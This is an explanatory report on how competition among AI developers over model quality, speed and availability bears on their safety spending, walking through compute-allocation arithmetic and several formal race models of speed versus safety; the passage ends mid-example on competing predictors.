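# How competition drives AI developers to maximise model performance and availability, and what this does to safety

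## What developers compete on and what safety work costs them

General AI systems are computer programs that answer questions, write software and do office work in response to ordinary language. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and China's DeepSeek, train the most capable systems and sell access to them. Besides price, these developers compete mainly on how good the answers are, how quickly they come, and whether the service is available when users want it. Competing on these takes chips, staff and time. Safety work, which is the testing, safeguards, monitoring and research meant to prevent harm from a model, takes them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes the concern that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to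 a less cautious one.

### From predicting words to doing work

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

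Developers score each prediction by its loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose the word after "the ship sailed into the" is "harbour". A model that gave "harbour" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. Developers then average the loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

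Customers pay for a repaired program or a sound summary of a contract, not for a low loss. To make a pretrained model good at such tasks, developers train it further on examples and feedback. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared loss after pretraining with task performance after this further training. The two usually improved together, but some models with similar losses performed differently. Among small versions of the open models Llama 2 and OLMo 2, with half a billion to a billion parameters, a lower loss sometimes went with worse task performance. These exceptions may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger. Still, it makes sense to use "predictive capability" to mean both accuracy in predicting text and success at the tasks customers pay for.

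Developers can more or less buy this capability. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), research spending has grown steeply because more data, more computing power and more computation per answer reliably produce better models.

### Seconds and minutes

Responsiveness is how quickly a system answers, and engineers call the delay latency. Latency is the wait for the first token plus the time the model takes to produce the rest. If the first token appears after one second and the model then produces 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 11 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, it takes six. Someone reading along may hardly notice the difference, but it adds up when a system works through a long task by calling the model repeatedly, with each call waiting for the one before. Saving five seconds on each of 200 calls saves almost 17 minutes.

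Speed also conflicts with other things customers want. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers does better on hard problems but takes longer. A chip that processes many users' requests together serves more people, but each waits a little longer. A speed figure therefore means little without the corresponding quality and price.

Availability is the share of time, and of requests, for which the service works. In a 30-day month, 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of failure, while 99% allows 7.2 hours. Uptime can overstate availability because developers also impose usage limits, which cap how much a customer may ask for in a given period. For example, a service that runs all day but turns away 200,000 of its 10 million requests at busy hours has 100% uptime, although it works for only 98% of requests.

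### One stock of chips

Developers need the same kind of chips for inference (running a trained model to answer users), capability research (training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods) and safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists testing, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and alignment (the attempt to give a model the aims its makers had in mind) as safety research.

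The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the problem as a single line:

$$x + s + i = 1$$

Here *x* is the share of computing power used for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for serving customers. The shares add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering at least one other. Gan starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. These figures come from a scenario based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from any developer's records.

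Suppose a developer in this scenario wants to double its safety share to 10%. It can take the five percentage points from customers, who then lose a ninth of the computing power that serves them and will notice slower answers or tighter limits. Or it can take them from capability research, which leaves customers' current service unchanged but means they get the better model later. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power, so a tenth less computing power slows research by about 5%. Over the scenario's 18 months, each point taken from research delays the finish by a little over three days.

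Developers buy more chips over a few years, but they mostly cannot do so over a few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a single shared pool of compute, bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and more demand than the pool can meet. At most 27% of the pool served paying customers in the first half of 2026.

The equation simplifies what happens in practice. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Gan acknowledges, so chips used for that research still contribute something to capability. A chip cluster built for training may also be poorly suited to inference. Customers' payments today help buy next year's chips, so serving customers is partly an investment in research.

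### Four ways safety work costs a competitor

Safety work can delay a release, use computing power, slow a model's answers, and lead the developer to refuse or withhold some uses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, similarly lists time and money, weaker performance, lost revenue and the possible loss of the advantage of being first.

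Safety testing delays a release because testers need a finished or nearly finished model. If they find that it gives dangerous help with, say, a weapon, engineers have to change it and the testers have to start again. The commercial harm from the delay depends on how quickly models become outdated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If a model sells well for about 26 weeks, and if rivals' releases determine when that period ends, three extra weeks of testing take up more than a tenth of it. This estimate is pessimistic because the previous model keeps selling in the meantime and some testing can run alongside other launch preparations.

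Developers gain less from speed, and from saving on safety, when the first-mover advantage is weak. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules it will face. They present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, in which the advantage is at least moderate.

Safety researchers and testers use chips before a model is released, and some safeguards keep using them afterwards. These safeguards run a second model to screen every conversation, so they need more computing power as the number of customers grows. If the screening model needs 5% as much computation as the main one, the developer needs 21 chips to do what 20 did before.

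Screening can also slow answers. A filter that reads the request before the main model starts adds its running time to the wait for the first token. If a filter must read the complete answer first, the developer can't show it word by word. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a speed limit makes self-driving cars safer but a worse product for people in a hurry.

Safety measures also lose developers some business. A filter meant to stop people from making a pathogen will sometimes block a biology teacher. If it wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day blocks 10,000 of them, and some of those users will try a competitor. The developer may also withhold an ability altogether, or sell it only to customers it has vetted.

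Developers can reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. A small, fast filter uses less computing power and adds less delay than a large one, but it misjudges more requests. Adding testers and chips shortens the testing period, up to a point. A low figure for one burden may therefore just mean that the developer has accepted more of another.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, TechCentral.ie reported. The statement appears in the part of the prospectus where companies list anything that might go wrong, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

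### Payment by the token, and how customers leave

Developers earn money mainly from subscriptions and from payment per token. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that the rest includes monthly plans such as "Pro" and "Max". The two arrangements create different incentives around availability. An outage immediately stops revenue from businesses that pay per token. Subscribers have already paid, so each further question adds to the developer's inference costs but not to its revenue, which is one reason for usage limits.

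A large fixed cost drives developers to compete on both performance and availability. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, observed that training a model costs a great deal and serving one more user costs very little. A training bill of $1 billion comes to $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $100 with 10 million, so a developer has strong reasons to win and keep customers. When chips are scarce, serving customers costs more than it appears to, because those chips could have been used for research.

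Vipra and Korinek expected these economics to push the most capable models towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Three years later, TechCentral.ie notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail by about four months on average.

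Customers can act on this because switching is often easy. A company's software typically connects to a model over the internet through a standard interface, and a programmer can switch it to another developer's model with modest changes. Some platforms route requests among models automatically. On Vercel, one such platform, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still kept nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so spending shifted less than volume did.

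Companies cannot always switch AI vendors easily. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, according to which 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject, and a company that could not cope with a sudden shutdown might still change supplier within a few months.

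### Would a developer without rivals behave differently?

Askell and colleagues claim that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they would if they had no competitors. This causal claim is different from the claim that developers do too little about safety, since a monopolist might also do too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images of a person made without their consent, where the victim bears the harm and the price of the product does not reflect it. This would be true however many developers there were. Even if every developer spent almost nothing on safety, that alone would not show that competition was the cause.

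*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: discounting (money now is worth more than money later), the hazard each developer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. A developer without rivals would face no contest, but it would still prefer to earn its revenue early.

Competition may raise spending on safety. Askell and colleagues point out that if customers can see which products are safer, they will pay more for those and avoid the others, and a company with a bad safety record will lose its reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the model provider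 may invest too little because others collect part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable safety spending for many types of accident, but finds that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes.

Whether competition encourages safety work probably depends on the type of harm. Customers notice when a coding tool deletes their files and can switch to another developer, but they have no similar way to notice a small chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic.

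"No rivals" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a monopoly, an agreement among developers to slow down, or a leader too far ahead for anyone to threaten. A monopolist might attract less investment and own fewer chips, leaving it less to spend on everything, including safety. Vipra and Korinek think a concentrated market could make developers take more account of safety risks, but they also warn that if everyone used the same model, a flaw in it would spread through the whole economy.

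Nobody can rerun the industry with a single developer, so researchers study the effects of competition indirectly. They can remove the rival from a formal model and recalculate, but the result depends on what they assumed about the value of winning and the cost of precautions. In experiments, they can randomly assign some people to compete and others not to, which is the cleanest way to isolate a cause, but the participants are not running AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that whether either method applies to real development depends on the conditions it represents. Market and operating data come from real developers, but rivalry grew at the same time as demand, investment and the abilities of the models, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs. Insiders and internal documents can give the reason for a particular decision, as with the "code red" memo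 in which OpenAI's chief executive told staff to put improving ChatGPT first. But people who explain their own decisions may have an interest in blaming a competitor, and even an honest manager may not know what the company would have done without one.

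## Race models: why rivals trade safety for speed

A race model is a formal model in which rivals gain from arriving first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Researchers usually solve it for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival would do better by changing only its own choice.

### How much safety a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first true AI. They assume this AI will be extremely powerful. Much of the later work builds on their model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

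Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *D*. Going just below that is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower stays out of the way as long as

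$$s - D \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because the leader's victory is already worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could win at just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. If the lead stays the same but enmity is 1, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

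The follower loses in both cases, but its presence still reduces safety because the leader cuts its own precautions to deter it from trying to overtake.

The result depends on how bad it is to lose, which is the enmity, *e*. Enmity is high when developers compete for a single large prize, but AI developers may not be in that position. The leading paid models have overtaken one another every few months, and a developer in second place still has customers. If enmity were only 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for total safety. But a developer that expects the first very powerful AI to settle the contest for good would behave as though *e* were close to 1, whatever the market looks like today.

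The model also assumes that safety's only downside is a lower chance of winning the race, so all of the risk in it comes from rivalry. A team with no rival would choose total safety. Real developers without rivals would still have to pay for testing and want revenue sooner. So the model can show how rivalry might erode safety, but not what fraction of real danger is due to rivalry.

### More teams, and more information

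Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know nobody's, including their own. A team may know its budget and staff but not its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than shortcuts do. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

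| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row is the easiest to check. If two teams both start at total safety and one cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it expects to win half the time, and each win now carries an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so it gains nothing. With five teams, the cut brings the same benefit, but the team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. It therefore makes the cut, the others reason in the same way, and safety falls to 0.4.

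Information increases the risk in this example because teams learn when cutting corners on safety could change who wins. A team takes more risk if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities have to choose a safety level based on their average prospects.

Extra teams don't always add danger, though. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give a 2.1% risk for two teams and 0.5% for five.

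The teams in this model choose once and can't react to what the others do. The result about information depends heavily on this assumption, as a later model shows.

### Dividing a budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Unlike Armstrong's teams, which have no budget to divide, these firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

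When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. This raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

Assuming a fixed pool helps isolate the effect of market structure, but the AI industry hasn't grown that way, because new developers bring new investors with them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider what happens when every firm has more to spend. AGI then always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In a small market, extra resources can improve safety because firms can pay for both speed and safety, but past a critical market size, extra resources reduce safety.

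At that same size, firms also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that winning with a safe AGI is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −3, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out gets −0.9, because a catastrophe would harm it too. Racing and winning, at −0.2, is better.

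This would explain why the head of an AI company might keep building AI while sincerely warning about it and asking for regulation. It doesn't show that any particular one is sincere. A company could make much the same public statements because it expects regulation to burden its rivals more than itself.

According to UChicago Harris, if a firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone may end up better off. But a developer won't convince its rivals if it can drop its policy whenever one of them releases something better. UChicago Harris also says a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. Its caution might be easier to believe than a firm's.

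Would cheaper computing power make developers safer? Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy computing power at a set price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The odds of avoiding disaster improve with the computing power spent on safety, but they worsen as performance rises, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. Safety and performance are

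$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

where *X* is the computing power spent on each, *α* and *β* set how fast the spending pays off, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent *θ* sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

In the standard example, *α* and *β* are both 0.5. Suppose chips become so cheap that every developer quadruples both budgets, which doubles performance. The extra safety spending would double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2 to the power *θ*. Overall, the odds rise by 41% if *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 29% if it is 1.5. More generally, when the developers are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and improves it if *θ* is smaller.

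Nobody has a good value for *θ*. Jensen and colleagues could cite many experiments on how performance grows with computing power, but far fewer on how safety grows with it. They also found their equilibria numerically rather than algebraically, so their claims are based on the cases they ran.

Giving just one developer a small subsidy lowers safety in many of the modelled cases, because that developer races harder. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can no longer compete, so the winner can be careful without losing its lead, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often lowers safety too. Backing the more responsible company may therefore make AI less safe, unless its backers can give it a very large lead.

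Their model also allows *θ* to be zero or negative, so that better performance leaves safety unchanged or even improves it. They give the example of self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are both capable and safe. Developers in that position can compete closely without neglecting safety. In Armstrong's model, safety can only slow a team down. That older assumption seems more accurate for work to prevent rare catastrophes, which customers can't see, than for work on faults they notice.

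### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than racing.

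There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm rises above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The safe course is therefore to "pace", or advance exactly as fast as the threshold does.

Whether the firms pace or race depends on how large the hazard is compared with the profits from speed. The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard is constant above the threshold. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and *g* is 0.5, then racing is faster than pacing by 0.5.

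If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth the danger even for the two firms together, and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of 0.5 × 2, or 1. When the hazard is above 1, slowing down is worth it even if its rival keeps racing, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not an equilibrium.

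Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would prefer both to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, where the hazard grows with distance from the threshold. A firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival catches up and then race again, while the rival races throughout. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits this way, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%, which is enough to make it race.

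This is more hopeful than Armstrong's model because the firms already earn profits, which a disaster would end. Patience and faster progress in safety also help. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

In this model, neither firm funds safety research, since the threshold rises by itself. This assumption is reasonable if universities and governments do most of that research. If the developers do it, a race could also take chips and staff away from safety research and slow the threshold's rise, which would make pacing harder to sustain. The model leaves out this possibility, which is a large part of what worries people about competition.

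Pacing can also depend on how soon firms see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a new AI model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly races can then build up a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is six months and *g* is 0.5, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazard, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. Each firm keeps to the pace because it expects its rival to race after discovering any cheating, and this threat weakens as the delay grows. At high hazard, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the delay by making progress on unreleased models public.

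Pacing requires the firms to know where the threshold is, and they have to find that out by testing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how tests fall behind. They line up dangerous abilities by severity, from mild to extreme, and describe the tests by how densely they cover each part of the line. The estimate of a model's danger is the most severe ability that any test detects. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold *y*\* when it has actually reached *y* is

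$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where *r* is the density of good tests, which they call test sensitivity. For example, let *r* be 2 everywhere and let the model be half a unit past the threshold. The chance of noticing is 63%. If the developer has built only half as many tests, *r* is 1 and the chance is 39%. The model would have to go a full unit past the threshold, twice as far, before the chance was 63% again.

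Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one of the barriers to good testing. It can stop developers from building up enough tests and from acting on the results. The formula measures what is lost when developers test too little, but it takes the amount of testing as given, so it doesn't show how much rivalry reduces testing. It does help identify a problem left out of the other race models, which assume that firms know the danger they face. A developer that cuts its testing to save time will also have less evidence that it ought to slow down.

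### What a proof settles

The models give different results on secrecy. In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes it harder to stay safe. Both results are correct under their models' assumptions. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information about a rival only to adjust their own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, and they hold back because they know their rival will see what they do.

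A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is enough to disprove some general claims. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-seeking rivals who understand their situation perfectly still pace themselves. This disproves the common claim that such rivals must race because whoever slows down will lose. Jensen's model similarly disproves the claims that cheaper computing power always makes AI more dangerous or always makes it safer.

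Evidence, rather than proof, has to establish which set of assumptions fits the industry. It would need to show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are more like teams that choose once or firms that watch each other, and whether the hazard they face is low, middling or high. They seem more like firms that watch each other, at least for released models, since developers study each other's products closely. There is very little evidence about the level of hazard, and whether rivals will race depends on it.

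### The prize and the shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Li Gan, quantifies a race among three developers. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capability research shortens the period.

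Keeping a powerful model in use adds hazard every month, and training a more powerful one adds hazard with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both kinds of hazard. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

Slowing down therefore lets developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at each level for longer. In Gan's calibration, the first effect is larger. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to risk, and neither rivals nor a common authority would want to do it. So the case for a slower pace depends on developers learning enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

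Two forces push each developer to go faster than the three would choose together.

In the contest for a commercial prize, a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but not certain to. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third when all three are level. In Armstrong's race, by contrast, the developer with the highest score always wins.

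The other is the shared hazard. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three have at stake, so each developer endangers the others by moving faster, but it ignores their losses when choosing its speed.

A developer racing two others will accept a month's delay only if it reduces total hazard by at least about 8.3%. Arriving a month later lowers the developer's expected payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from receiving the money later and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. The delay protects all three developers, but the one that delays counts only its own third of the benefit, so the reduction in hazard must be three times its loss.

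Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the only loss is the 0.25% from waiting. Because they weigh that loss against the whole benefit of the delay, together they would accept any month of delay that reduced hazard by more than 0.25%. That threshold is one thirty-third of the reduction a racing developer would require.

The table shows the outcome with both forces, with each one alone, and with neither. The figure of 37 months in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

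| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Shared hazard, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, with each developer counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

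A common rule with no limit on delay would nearly halt capability research. This would suit the developers even without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The last row is probably more relevant to policy. If the developers could agree on at most one extra year, the risk would still be 47%.

The share of the difference due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest first or second. If he removes it first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total difference. The average of the two shares is 65%.

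The answer depends on the order because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds behaves as though every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Asking what share of the race comes from the contest is a little like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The 91% figure is the correct answer to one particular question, but quoting it alone as the effect of competition would be misleading.

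A second reason for caution is that Gan assumes racing developers put half their computing power into research, a figure he takes from a scenario rather than deriving. He then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose that share. This supports a useful inference, but one with many conditions. If developers really do put half their computing power into research, and the rest of the scenario is right, then impatience and shared hazard can't explain their choice and something like a contest must.

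Most of the rest of the scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including the 18 months, the 75% risk at full speed, and the 40% risk when outside assessors check each company. Gan treats these figures as illustrative judgments, and they are not estimates of what any developer faces. The value of the prize is also an assumption.

When he lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the difference, depending on the order in which the factors are counted, and averages 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, impatience and shared hazard are enough to push research past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. These aren't directly comparable because the surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, but someone who thinks the risk is that low can't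 use this model to blame the contest.

Customers don't matter to the developers in this model either, because computing power that serves them earns nothing that affects the outcome. Developers also can't change their research share during the race. A developer that has to keep its service running to pay its bills might put less computing power into research than Gan's racers do. Gan examines that choice in a separate model of how to divide computing power.

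### What would slow the race

In Gan's model, more effective safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset part of the gain by racing faster. If they learned 25% more from each month of safety research and kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

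Adding developers makes the race worse. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. These calculations hold the total hazard at a given pace constant, regardless of the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated, which range from one to five developers.

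In Gan's model, every new firm has its own chips, while Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed pool among the firms. Both find more danger with more firms, so this result doesn't depend entirely on either assumption about resources, though both models also assume a reward for being first.

In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, even with no one to enforce it. No developer could get ahead, so none would gain an advantage in the contest by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so the developer would bear the full hazard that its research added.

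This result depends heavily on every developer publishing its findings immediately. If findings come out a few months late, the developer that made them has a few months' lead. If some research stays private, developers can still race each other in that research. Rivals abroad could read the findings without publishing their own. Publishing a finished model's parameters, as developers of open-weight models do, is far less than the result requires.

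In Gan's model, if only one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three.

When one developer shows restraint, its rivals may slow down or speed up depending on the size of the prize, which is hard to know from outside. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one slows the others if the prize is more than three times the stake that each developer keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times the stake, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others. These results qualify the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a credible commitment to caution slows competitors.

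A voluntary agreement on speed wouldn't hold either. If developers agreed to the pace set by the common rule, each would gain by secretly going faster, as long as the others kept their word. This pessimistic result comes partly from Gan's assumption that developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain an agreement because they can detect cheating and respond to it.

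Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord does not limit how fast developers work, so each would gain as much from speeding up as before, and in the model the race continues at the same pace.

Audits could still lower the risk by making developers do more for safety. To test this generously, Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer gives to safety from 5% to 25%. The developers put the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The figures assume that developers would stop serving customers to stay in the race, which is hard to believe of companies that depend on revenue. The model also cannot represent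 an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw and persuades a company to delay a release.

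## Models of competition for customers

In most race models, the reward goes largely to whoever finishes first. Developers also compete for customers, and this competition has no end point. A developer whose model is slightly worse or slower than a rival's loses some users this month and may win them back with its next release. Researchers have modelled how companies in this position choose their predictions and waiting times, and how they divide their computing power.

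### Competing on accuracy

A developer without rivals would normally train its model to minimise average error. A developer with rivals may not, because it gains most from being right where the others are wrong. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Regression Equilibrium*, use the example of websites that estimate what a flat will sell for. Each user rewards one site whose estimate is within a certain distance of the true price, choosing at random if several qualify, and rewards no site if none does.

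Suppose that 60% of flats of a certain kind sell for $300,000 and 40% for $400,000, that nobody can tell in advance which price a flat will fetch, and that users of price-estimate sites tolerate an error of up to $20,000. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is $340,000, which satisfies no one. A single site would do best to estimate $300,000, which satisfies 60% of users. If a second site gives the same estimate, it gets half of those users, or 30% of the total, but if it estimates $400,000, it gets 40%. The second site therefore deliberately gives an estimate that will be wrong for most users. Users benefit because each of them can find a site that is right.

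Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that in a contest like this, on any finite sample of users, there is always an equilibrium, where no site gains by changing its predictions. The sites come close to one if they take turns improving their predictions against the others'. The proof assumes that users accept an answer that is good enough. If every user instead goes to the most accurate site, there may be no equilibrium. In one of their examples with two sites, whatever the two predict, one of them can win about two-thirds of the users by switching to a new predictor. Many buyers of AI services want the best model available, so developers may keep changing their models without reaching an equilibrium.

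### When better models serve users worse

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that improving every provider's model can leave users worse served. Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that a single predictor could achieve.

The main example has three providers. Suppose 1,000 users have the same question, of whom 600 need answer A and 400 need answer B. The providers can't tell these users apart, so each must give everyone the same answer. Users find out which providers give the answer they need and choose at random among equally good ones.

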